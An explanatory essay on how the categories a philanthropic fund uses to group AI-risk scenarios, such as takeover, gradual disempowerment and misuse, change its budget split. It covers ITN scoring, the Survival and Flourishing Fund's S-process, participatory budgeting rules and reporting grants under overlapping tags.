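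If the fund calculates by category under carving A, misalignment has a weight of 70 and a proportional share of $210 million. It gets $200 million from outside, so the fund gives it only $10 million. Secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment can get at most $5 million each if they divide this equally, because the outside money for takeover counts against the whole category's share.

### Scoring problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability

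People who choose between causes often use a framework that takes outside spending into account. It asks how important a problem is, how neglected it is and how tractable it is. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the original version to Coefficient Giving and gives each factor a numerical definition:

- Importance (or scale): the good done by solving the whole problem.
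- Tractability (or solvability): the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.
- Neglectedness: how few people or dollars the problem already has.

Marginal value, the good done per extra person or dollar, equals importance times tractability divided by existing resources. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. It also considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern. If tractability stays constant, the framework gives the same marginal value as the curve with η at 1.

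An estimate of marginal value applies to the problem as the assessor has defined it. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other AI risks. Suppose 50 people work on gradual disempowerment, and doubling the workforce on either takeover or gradual disempowerment would solve 10 percent of that problem. Suppose also that takeover has a weight of 40 and gradual disempowerment a weight of 15, as in the earlier example.

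| Problem as defined | Importance | People | Good per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 40 | 1,000 | 0.0040 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 15 | 50 | 0.0300 |
| Both as one problem | 55 | 1,050 | 0.0052 |
| Importance of both, people from the second only | 55 | 50 | 0.1100 |

When the two categories are assessed separately, an extra person appears more than seven times as valuable in gradual disempowerment as in takeover. Merging them reduces the estimate for gradual disempowerment to less than a fifth of its separate value. The merged figure is a correct average for new people who spread out in proportion to the existing staff, but it is a poor guide for someone who can choose where to work. The last row is wrong because it combines the importance of a broad problem with the staff of a narrow one, which gives almost four times the correct figure for gradual disempowerment.

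Robert Wiblin, who developed this version of the framework at 80,000 Hours, warned that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. He didn't think such findings were wrong, but comparing a narrow problem with a broad one could mislead, he thought, and a motivated person "could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently". To guard against this, he suggests describing the scope of each problem first and using the same definition for scale and neglectedness.

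Broadening a problem can also raise its score. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on back-of-the-envelope calculations with this framework, calls this trick the "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose the problem is vaccinating 100 people, and someone redefines it to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are extremely hard to reach. Importance rises about 1,000-fold, but neglectedness hardly changes because nobody was working on the extra people.

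Tractability should fall about 1,000-fold, but assessors often assume that it varies by no more than 100-fold between problems. They think few problems are even ten times less tractable than usual, because with logarithmic returns such a problem would need ten doublings of effort, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the progress that one doubling normally makes. If they cut tractability by a factor of only 100, the vaccination project looks ten times better than before, although the money would reach the same 100 people.

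This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. The essay's example is "preparing for the intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly accelerates its own progress. If success includes an ideal division of resources beyond Earth, it is enormously important, but people today may be unable to affect most of what makes it so. A weight for AI takeover has the same weakness. It covers the whole danger, but any given line of research may be able to remove only part of it, however much money it receives.

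Very narrow problems also distort neglectedness scores. If one poor person who receives no aid counts as a problem, spending on it is zero, and dividing by zero makes the value of helping that person infinite, even if helping anyone else in poverty would do as much good. 80,000 Hours avoids extreme scores by assuming that every problem already attracts at least $1 million, unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. But that minimum applies to each problem, so splitting a neglected problem into ten adds $9 million of imaginary spending. Dividing problems by time raises a similar difficulty. A commenter on *How scale is often misused as a metric and how to fix it* asked whether malaria now and malaria in five years would count as different problems if mosquito nets did twice as much good now.

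Supporters of the framework can reply that it works well for comparing problems of similar kind and breadth. *ITN 201* accepts it for quick comparisons such as malaria and diabetes. For other cases, the essay recommends splitting a broad problem into narrower ones, defining the problem by the work that the assessor counts as investment, or skipping the framework and estimating what a particular project would achieve. The 80,000 Hours guide *How to choose which world problem to focus on* also suggests that people already committed to an area can use the same questions to compare projects within it. Averaging obscures fewer differences when the units are smaller, and a fund that assesses single projects is again estimating the value of each one directly.

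### Fixed budgets and exchange rates

Setting a fixed budget for each cause implies a relative value for the good each one produces, even if the funder refuses to compare them. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere imagined a funder with two causes that produce different kinds of good, "greens" and "reds". In the first year, the funder chooses a grant that yields 10 greens over an equally expensive one that would yield 2 reds. It also chooses a grant that yields 3 reds over an equally expensive one that would yield 5 greens. If these choices reflect its values, one green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

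The next year, the opportunities are worse for green and better for red, but the two budgets stay the same. Suppose the funder now pays for 2 greens and turns down 4 reds that would cost the same in total. One green must then be worth more than 2 reds, which contradicts the funder's choices in the first year.

The contradiction leaves the funder with fewer greens and fewer reds than it could have had. It could have moved one grant's money from red to green in the first year, losing 3 reds and gaining 5 greens, and moved the same amount back in the second year, losing 2 greens and gaining 4 reds. It would have ended up with 3 more greens and 1 more red, so Sempere's point holds however anyone compares greens with reds.

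Redrawing categories can change these implied values within a single year. With logarithmic returns and an equal split under carving A, the last dollar spent on takeover does 40/19.0 = 2.1 units of good, while the last dollar spent on the open power grab does 10/33.3 = 0.3. A fund satisfied with this division must care seven times as much about a unit of harm from power grabs as about a unit from takeover. Under carving B, which moves two other scenarios to a different heading, both figures are 1.2, so a fund satisfied with that division must care about the two equally.

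Sempere considered letting the causes trade, but objected that the prices would depend on arbitrary facts such as each side's stubbornness and negotiating skill. He preferred that the funder estimate relative values and equalize marginal values across causes and years. He admitted that such estimates were "very rudimentary" for speculative work on the long-term future, but guessed that better ones would cost a large foundation less than $10 million.

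Sempere thought Open Philanthropy had a version of this problem, and quoted its 2017 plan to give each bucket of capital its own standard for judging grants. The plan included two partial remedies. Each bucket could save money for later, so the green bucket in the example could have waited for a better year. Open Philanthropy also found it appealing to give up a modest, ordinary amount of good on one worldview for a huge and unusual amount on another, which would allow the largest of the missed trades. He called this principle inelegant, since a funder with consistent relative values would make the smaller trades too.

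### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest funder is Jaan Tallinn, gives most of its money to reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. For years, it has used marginal value curves to allocate its grants. It calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and its evaluators "recommenders".

1. Each evaluator enters a curve for each applicant they assess, showing the value of the next dollar at every level of funding.
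2. The funder enters similar curves for the evaluators, showing how valuable it is to let each one direct more money.
3. An algorithm takes turns on the evaluators' behalf. At each turn, it gives a small amount to the applicant that the evaluator values most at the margin, taking into account what the applicant has already received.
4. The evaluators discuss their disagreements, revise their curves and run the simulation again until a deadline.

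The funder can then adjust the results. In the 2021 round, $1,000 was allocated each turn. Evaluators used three numbers to describe a curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and how sharply the curve bends between those two points.

Taking turns gives a different result from averaging. Suppose one evaluator thinks the first dollars for an audit team are worth 10 and another thinks they are worth nothing. The team still gets funded on the first evaluator's turns. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the system generally favors projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. In 2025 the fund added an artificial evaluator whose curves average everyone else's, giving each person equal influence.

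The curves contain no risk categories, but the fund has organized some of its evaluators by theme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a main track, a fairness track and a freedom track, each with its own evaluators. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, didn't have to fit under one heading, because evaluators in all three tracks recommended money for it: $192,000 from the main track, $265,000 from freedom and $15,000 from fairness, plus $76,000 from the artificial evaluator. Evaluators crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the fund considered the distinctions less meaningful that year. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes the same three tracks, along with separate theme rounds.

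Applicants can still affect the result by how they divide their work into applications. Suppose the marginal value of funding an organization falls in a straight line from 10 to 0 over its first $1 million, and the round's money runs out when the best remaining opportunities are worth 5. The organization gets $500,000. If it splits its work into two applications and evaluators give each one the original curve, it gets $1 million. If they recognize that each half can use only $500,000, each gets $250,000 and the total doesn't change. The 2025 list has separate entries for technical research and algorithm design at the Agent Foundations Field Network, with recommendations of $165,000 and $79,000. As with fast and slow takeover, whether the split affected the total depends on whether the two entries cover separate sets of opportunities.

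The same arithmetic rewards applicants who exaggerate how much they could spend. If an organization convinced evaluators that it could use $2 million instead of $1 million, its marginal value curve would be flatter and it would get twice as much money, even though the value of its first dollar hadn't changed.

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced in *Lightcone Commons* a platform that would extend the process beyond one fund by letting several funders use it together. He expected them to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due by October 23 and a new round every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed another $10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures, planned to give about $5 million. Funders can rank projects themselves, rank evaluators whose judgment they want to follow, or combine the two.

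When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. In Habryka's example, one funder would support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If the first has a budget of $3 million and the second $1 million, the first pays $75,000 of the shared part and the second $25,000, so each contributes $75,000 in all. Since the shares are proportional, the first funder would pay the same total if it divided its budget between two accounts.

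The first funder could pay less by pretending not to care about the project. The second funder would then cover the whole $150,000, and the first would have $75,000 more for other projects it favors. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system somewhat, but argues that they can't do so without making it obvious.

Mowshowitz was also an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and his report shows how much work the method takes. More than 200 applications remained after an initial filter, and evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application if they divided the time equally. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and still found it impossible to keep track of so many applications. Evaluators don't have to write a full assessment of every application, but according to a commenter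 on *Lightcone Commons*, they do have to skim or familiarize themselves with each one. Habryka's platform drops that requirement, so specialists can stay within their fields. The division into fields may then influence which projects anyone looks at, even though the fields have no budgets.

### The need for a common scale

Valuing projects directly requires someone to compare different kinds of benefit. In the five-project table, outside oversight might mainly protect political freedom, while pathogen safeguards mainly save lives. If staff decide that freedom matters twice as much as they had assumed, the values for oversight double to 14, 8, 4 and 2, and its budget rises from $10 million to $20 million. If they decide it matters half as much, the first step is worth only 3.5 and oversight gets nothing. Reasonable people could make either judgment, so whether oversight gets any money can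 depend on who decides, even when the categories stay the same.

This is the strongest reason to keep separate budgets. Karnofsky's comparison of chickens and people was even more sensitive to such a judgment. A fixed budget limits how much damage a wrong exchange rate can do, and specialists can compare grants within a field without settling the rate. Sempere would reply that the fund is using some rate anyway, and may be using a different one each year. He is right that the fund will miss chances to move money to better uses, but a funder with little confidence in its estimates might accept missing a few to avoid abandoning a field by mistake.

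The S-process requires less agreement among evaluators than a single table does. Each evaluator needs a scale that covers all the projects they assess, but taking turns doesn't require comparing one evaluator's numbers with another's. If an evaluator doubled every value, the order of their choices would stay the same. Mowshowitz found it difficult to use even an individual scale, because one marginal value had to reflect many conflicting considerations.

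A drawback of avoiding comparisons between evaluators is that the result depends on who they are and how much money each one directs. If a funder replaces one evaluator who controls $5 million with two like-minded ones who control $5 million each, twice as much money is spent according to their shared view. This is the same problem as splitting a worldview in two. The funder can correct for it by lowering both evaluators' curves, but first has to notice that the two are near-duplicates.

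### Projects that affect one another

Separate curves also leave out interactions between projects. Suppose two audit teams would each do 10 units of good alone, but only 12 together because they would find mostly the same flaws. The algorithm counts each team as worth 10 and funds both. But once the first team is funded, the second adds only 2, so its grant would do more good in almost any other project.

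The opposite error is harder to notice. A law that lets auditors inspect AI companies and a supply of trained auditors may each do little without the other. If each costs $10 million and does 2 units of good alone, but the pair does 20, the fund in the example would reject both when considering them separately, because its weakest grant is worth 5. Considered as one $20 million project, the pair would do 10 units of good per $10 million, as much as the best step in the table. The same problem arises when a project needs a large minimum sum before it achieves anything, and the fund should evaluate that sum as a single grant.

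The Survival and Flourishing Fund has dealt with one kind of interaction by making decisions in sequence. In 2023 it shared many applicants with Lightspeed Grants, another program that Tallinn funded, so it waited for Lightspeed's decisions and took them into account to avoid giving anyone too much. This works for two grants to the same organization, because the second grant starts further along the same curve. It doesn't help when different organizations do similar work, unless evaluators know about the overlap and revise their curves.

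A pool of 200 applications contains 19,900 pairs, far too many for anyone to check. Categories can help because duplicated work is most likely among projects with similar aims. A specialist in misalignment, for example, can look for duplicates among the misalignment projects. The fund can group projects for this purpose without giving any group a budget. But it should also look for dependencies between groups, since a technical auditor and a legal reformer may rely on each other's work even if different specialists review their applications.

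## Checking and reporting a budget under several sets of categories

A fund that pays for projects one at a time still needs categories to tell donors what the money went to, and the answer can vary with the categories it uses. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund broke down the $34.33 million total for its 2025 round in two ways, by the evaluators' track (main, fairness or freedom) and by the aims that applicants had flagged on their forms.

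| Evaluators' track | $ million | Applicants' stated aim | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14.97 | Neither fairness nor freedom | 18.91 |
| Freedom | 13.99 | Both | 10.71 |
| Fairness | 1.80 | Fairness only | 3.60 |
| Averaged evaluator | 3.58 | Freedom only | 1.11 |

Fairness evaluators recommended 5 percent of the money, and freedom evaluators recommended 41 percent. Applications aimed only at fairness received 10 percent, and those aimed only at freedom received 3 percent. When applications aimed at both are included in each total, fairness received 42 percent and freedom 34 percent. Every grant is the same size in all three counts, but freedom got nearly eight times as much as fairness by the first, less than a third as much by the second, and somewhat less by the third.

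The counts differ because evaluators often recommended money for applications outside their own track. Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed at freedom received $11.82 million from all sources, so at least $2.17 million of the freedom evaluators' money went to applications that hadn't flagged freedom. Freedom evaluators also funded organizations that few readers would associate with freedom. They supplied all $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters and 97 percent of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its warnings about AI takeover.

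The fund had estimated that the main track would distribute $6 million to $12 million and the fairness and freedom tracks $2 million to $4 million each. At the midpoints of those ranges, fairness and freedom would each have received a fifth of the money. Instead, the freedom evaluators directed three and a half times the top of their range, and the fairness evaluators directed less than the bottom of theirs. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its main rounds have regularly exceeded their estimates since late 2022, but a larger round doesn't explain this difference because it would by itself have raised both tracks. The totals don't show whether the funder trusted the freedom evaluators more or whether those evaluators found more that they wanted to support.

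The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tracks for a political reason. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) argues that some values become associated with the left or the right, and that a search for bipartisan consensus can then neglect them even if everyone would benefit. The fund therefore appoints separate evaluators who hold each value. This resembles worldview diversification, and it is a reason to categorize evaluators even when the projects are not categorized.

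But freedom and fairness overlap. Under freedom, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks how to avoid concentrations of authority, and under fairness it warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power among a privileged few. A project against power concentration fits both, which may help explain why 31 percent of the 2025 money went to applications with both aims. Applicants also had little to lose by flagging both, since evaluators in every track could consider every eligible application.

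For 2026, the fund kept its estimate of $2 million to $4 million for each of the two special tracks, even though freedom evaluators had just directed $14 million. It raised the main track's estimate to $10 million to $20 million and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It planned to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November.

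A third count of the 2025 round gives a much steadier result. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns each of the 89 recipients to one or two causes based on its website. The minimum for a cause covers only organizations that work mainly on it, and the maximum adds the full grants of those that also fit another cause. AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, or 82 to 89 percent. Only 7 percent of the money went to organizations with two causes, so the total for AI can't change much. It is stable partly because the "AI" category is broad enough to include misalignment, power concentration and gradual disempowerment.

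### Which grants a total covers

Totals also depend on which grants are counted. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. An outside count of its AI safety grants came to about $400 million, or 14 percent more. It added up the public grants of two of its funds, one for transformative AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. The two figures cover different sets of grants, so they could both be correct.

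Coefficient Giving also counts biosecurity separately, at $65 million for 2025. Anyone estimating its spending on mass-harm misuse has to decide how much of that to include, since some biosecurity work guards against pathogens that AI helped to design. Adding all of it would raise the 2025 total from $351 million to $416 million but would hardly affect the growth rate, because both totals slightly more than doubled from 2024.

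Annual totals also depend on how multi-year grants are counted. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Counting the grant as a commitment puts the full amount in the year of the decision, while spreading it evenly over the three years gives about $23 million a year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million similarly includes $9.71 million in matching pledges, which recipients get only if they raise money from other donors. Without the pledges, the round comes to $24.62 million. Pledges made up $1.39 million of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.61 million grant, so the institute's share of the round depends heavily on whether they are counted.

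### A check in five steps

So far, only the descriptions of the money have changed. To find out whether the categories affect what projects receive, a fund has to run its allocation rule more than once:

1. List the scenarios or projects without category labels, and give each a weight.
2. Write down at least three carvings that real parties hold.
3. Apply the rule to each carving, keeping the budget, the list and the weights the same.
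4. Record the lowest and highest amount that each scenario receives.
5. Accept the range, change the rule, or keep one carving and defend it openly.

The second step uses sets of categories that real parties use or propose, because the result depends on which sets the staff try. Almost any rule would look stable across three nearly identical sets, and an absurd set could make a reasonable rule look bad. Staff could use the categories from Google DeepMind, the International AI Safety Report and 80,000 Hours, or the proposals their own colleagues are arguing about.

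If the people who supply the weights will see categories, the fund should collect separate weights under each set of categories, preferably from different people for each set. Otherwise the third step holds the weights fixed even though the list of categories may have distorted them.

The table applies the check to the $100 million example, using carvings A, B and C. Each cell gives the lowest and highest amounts in millions of dollars. The column for distorted weights uses proportional shares, but with weights from staff who lean halfway toward an even split. The last row shows how much money the fund reallocates when it switches from A to C.

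| Scenario | Equal shares | Square root | Distorted weights | 15% floor | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 19.0–33.3 | 29.9–36.9 | 29.5–36.7 | 37.8–40.0 | 40.0 |
| Secret loyalty | 7.1–15.0 | 11.2–15.3 | 11.1–15.0 | 14.2–15.0 | 15.0 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 7.1–25.0 | 11.2–19.7 | 11.1–20.0 | 14.2–15.0 | 15.0 |
| Open power grab | 8.3–33.3 | 9.2–19.8 | 9.2–21.7 | 10.0–15.0 | 10.0 |
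| Mass-harm misuse | 25.0–33.3 | 22.7–27.9 | 22.5–26.7 | 18.9–20.0 | 20.0 |
| Moved from A to C | 31.7 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 0 |

Under equal shares, changing the categories reallocates nearly a third of the budget, and the highest amount for the open power grab is four times the lowest. A fund that finds this should change the rule. With the 15 percent floor, changing the categories reallocates $5 million, which a board could reasonably accept, since nobody knows these weights to within five points. If the weights are distorted, the fund should keep the formula and change how it asks for them.

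Before it runs the check, the fund should decide how wide a range it will tolerate. If staff see the results first, those who like the current budget can call any range acceptable.

A fund might also keep a carving that fails. Suppose it uses equal shares and prefers carving C to B because it has hired a specialist in gradual disempowerment who is finding good grants. It can publish that reason and the cost, $16.7 million taken from takeover and misuse. Other people can then dispute whether the specialist's grants are worth that much, which they couldn't do if the fund published only its headings.

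Passing the check with three carvings doesn't prove that a rule is carving-invariant. Five scenarios can be sorted into categories in 52 ways, few enough to try them all in a spreadsheet. Equal shares would give takeover between $16.7 million and $50 million, depending on the sorting. The lowest amount comes from grouping takeover with pathogen attacks and giving every other scenario its own category, which hardly anybody would propose. The full range shows how much someone could change the amount by choosing categories for that purpose, while the range across A, B and C shows how much it might vary when staff choose categories without trying to influence the result.

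### Who gains from a separate category

Under equal shares, it is possible to work out in advance who will ask for a new category. Suppose there are *k* categories and a scenario holds a fraction *p* of the weight in its own. It receives *p*/*k* of the budget now, and it would receive 1/(*k* + 1) in a category of its own. It therefore gains from leaving if

*p* < *k* / (*k* + 1).

The budget share of the scenarios that stay in the original category changes from (1 − *p*)/*k* to 1/(*k* + 1), so it rises if *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). If there are three categories before the split, the shares of both the separated scenario and the remaining ones rise whenever the separated scenario held between a quarter and three quarters of the original category's weight.

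Under carving B, gradual disempowerment makes up 37.5 percent of power concentration. Making it a separate category doubles its funding from $12.5 million to $25 million and raises funding for the two remaining scenarios from $20.8 million to $25 million. Everyone who works on the old category therefore has a reason to support the split, while the people who lose funding work on other categories and may not be part of the discussion. Under carving A, gradual disempowerment makes up only 21 percent of misalignment. Separating it would still greatly increase its funding, but the rest of misalignment would lose $1.2 million, so people working on that category might object.

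A floor mostly gives people a reason to put small risks in their own categories. With a floor of 15 percent, a scenario with a weight of 3 could get $15 million this way, five times its proportional share. Splitting a large category finely enough can also increase its total. If staff split takeover under carving B into four categories with weights of 10, each gets the floor and takeover's total rises from $40 million to $60 million. Misuse falls to the floor, and power concentration drops from $40 million to $25 million.

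People in these cases may be acting honestly, since a specialist who studies a risk closely will notice distinctions that others miss and may think they deserve separate headings. A fund that has to use floors or equal shares can require the person who proposes a category to show how the rule would divide the money with and without it, and can let someone outside the affected categories make the decision.

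The Survival and Flourishing Fund limits splitting by its applicants. Anyone who applies to more than one of its 2026 rounds must submit distinct projects, each with its own team, budget and plan for impact. Universities and other large organizations can also send several applications, but only from distinct labs or projects. These conditions address the worry that two applications might rely on the same opportunities. They don't determine which round a project belongs in, which can matter because only a theme round's evaluators review its applications. The people who approve the fund's advance grants may also move an application to a theme round where they think it has a better chance.

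### What participatory budgeting protects

Cities that let residents vote on part of the budget, a practice called participatory budgeting, face the same question about projects. Someone who wants to renovate a school can propose one project or several, such as painting the interior and buying furniture. *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (Faliszewski and Talmon, 2018) considers votes in which each resident can approve any number of projects. Each project has a fixed cost, and the city either funds it in full or rejects it.

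*Splitting monotonicity* requires that if a funded project is divided into parts with the same total cost and the same supporters, the city still funds at least one part. *Merging monotonicity* requires that if several funded projects with exactly the same supporters are combined into one, the city funds the combined project.

Faliszewski and Talmon tested nine rules, which combine three measures of a voter's satisfaction (how many approved projects win, how much those winning projects cost, or whether any approved project wins) with three ways of choosing projects. Eight rules satisfy splitting monotonicity, five satisfy merging monotonicity, and four satisfy both.

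One of their examples shows how grouping projects can change which ones get funded. The budget is 4 and there are three voters. All three approve three small projects that cost 1 each, and two of them also approve two larger projects that cost 2 each. A rule that maximizes the number of winning projects each voter approves, summed over voters, funds the small ones, which score 3 × 3 = 9. If their proposer combines them into one project that costs 3, it scores only 3, and the two larger projects win with a score of 4, even though the voters' preferences and the total cost of the small projects haven't changed. A rule that instead counted the cost of the winning projects each voter approves would fund the combined project, which would score 9 against 8 for the two larger ones.

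These conditions are weaker than carving-invariance. They protect the proposer of a winning project from losing everything because of how the project was packaged, but they don't stop anyone from gaining through packaging. In reverse, the example shows a losing project that wins after its proposer splits it in three, which splitting monotonicity allows. Splitting monotonicity also allows most parts of a split project to go unfunded. If the rule counts only whether each voter has at least one winning project, funding one part satisfies all of the project's supporters, and the rest of the money can go to other people's projects. A fund that chose grants by vote would therefore need to check both whether splitting can hurt a project and whether it can help.

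Splitting can also spread a group's votes too thinly. In *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (Skowron, Szufa and colleagues, 2020), each voter divides one coin among the projects. Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 10 and 20 projects that cost 1 each. Sixty voters spread their coins evenly over the first ten projects, and forty spread theirs evenly over the last ten. Each of the first ten gets 6 coins and each of the others gets 4, so a rule that funds projects in order of support picks the first ten and funds nothing the forty voters supported. If the forty had proposed only four projects, each would have received 10 coins and all four would have been funded.

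Skowron and colleagues avoid this by giving each voter an equal share of the budget. When a project has more support than it needs, the surplus goes to its supporters' other choices. When no project has enough, the rule can drop the weakest one and move its support in the same way. The sixty voters then get six projects, which leaves money for four of the others, and the forty no longer need to agree on a short list beforehand. If a fund lets its advisers vote, the result therefore depends less on how finely each camp divides its proposals.

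### Reporting by several tags

In a published budget, a fund can tag each grant with every category that applies and report three figures for each tag: the money for grants with only that tag, the money for grants that also have other tags, and the total. The US National Institutes of Health reports its research spending in overlapping categories, so one project can count toward several and the category totals don't add up to its budget.

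Suppose the $100 million fund uses proportional shares and tags secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment as both misalignment and power concentration. Its report would look like this, in millions of dollars:

| Tag | Only this tag | Any grant with this tag |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 40 | 70 |
| Power concentration | 10 | 40 |
| Misuse | 20 | 20 |

The first column adds up to 70, and the remaining 30 is the overlap between misalignment and power concentration. A journalist could no longer mistake a change of headings for a cut of $30 million, because the table shows the figures from both carvings A and B. People who disagree about where gradual disempowerment belongs can each find the total that matches their view.

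Some readers will still want one number per category. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* offers midpoints as best guesses, and these have the advantage of adding up to the total, because taking the midpoint divides each two-cause grant in half. Here the midpoints would be 55, 25 and 20. Dividing evenly is a choice, though, and an audit team might spend nine tenths of its time on takeover. The fund should print the minimum and maximum beside any such figure.

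Each added tag doubles the number of possible combinations. Two tags make four, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's count by stated aim, but five make 32, and few people would read a table that long. A short table is better, published with a list of every grant, its amount and its tags so that readers can regroup the grants themselves. The list should also show which amounts are conditional and how many years each grant covers.

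The Survival and Flourishing Fund already publishes how much each track recommended for each organization. But it describes the purpose of nearly every grant as general support, so anyone sorting the grants by risk has to guess from what each organization does. A year after making a general grant, the fund could ask the recipient how it divided the money and correct the grant's risk tags.

Recipients and program officers may be tempted to claim every fashionable tag. This does little harm as long as tags affect only the report, but if next year's budget depends on this year's tagged totals, an extra tag becomes as valuable as an extra category. The fund can reduce the temptation by having someone who doesn't manage the grants assign the tags, and by leaving those totals out of the formula that divides the money.
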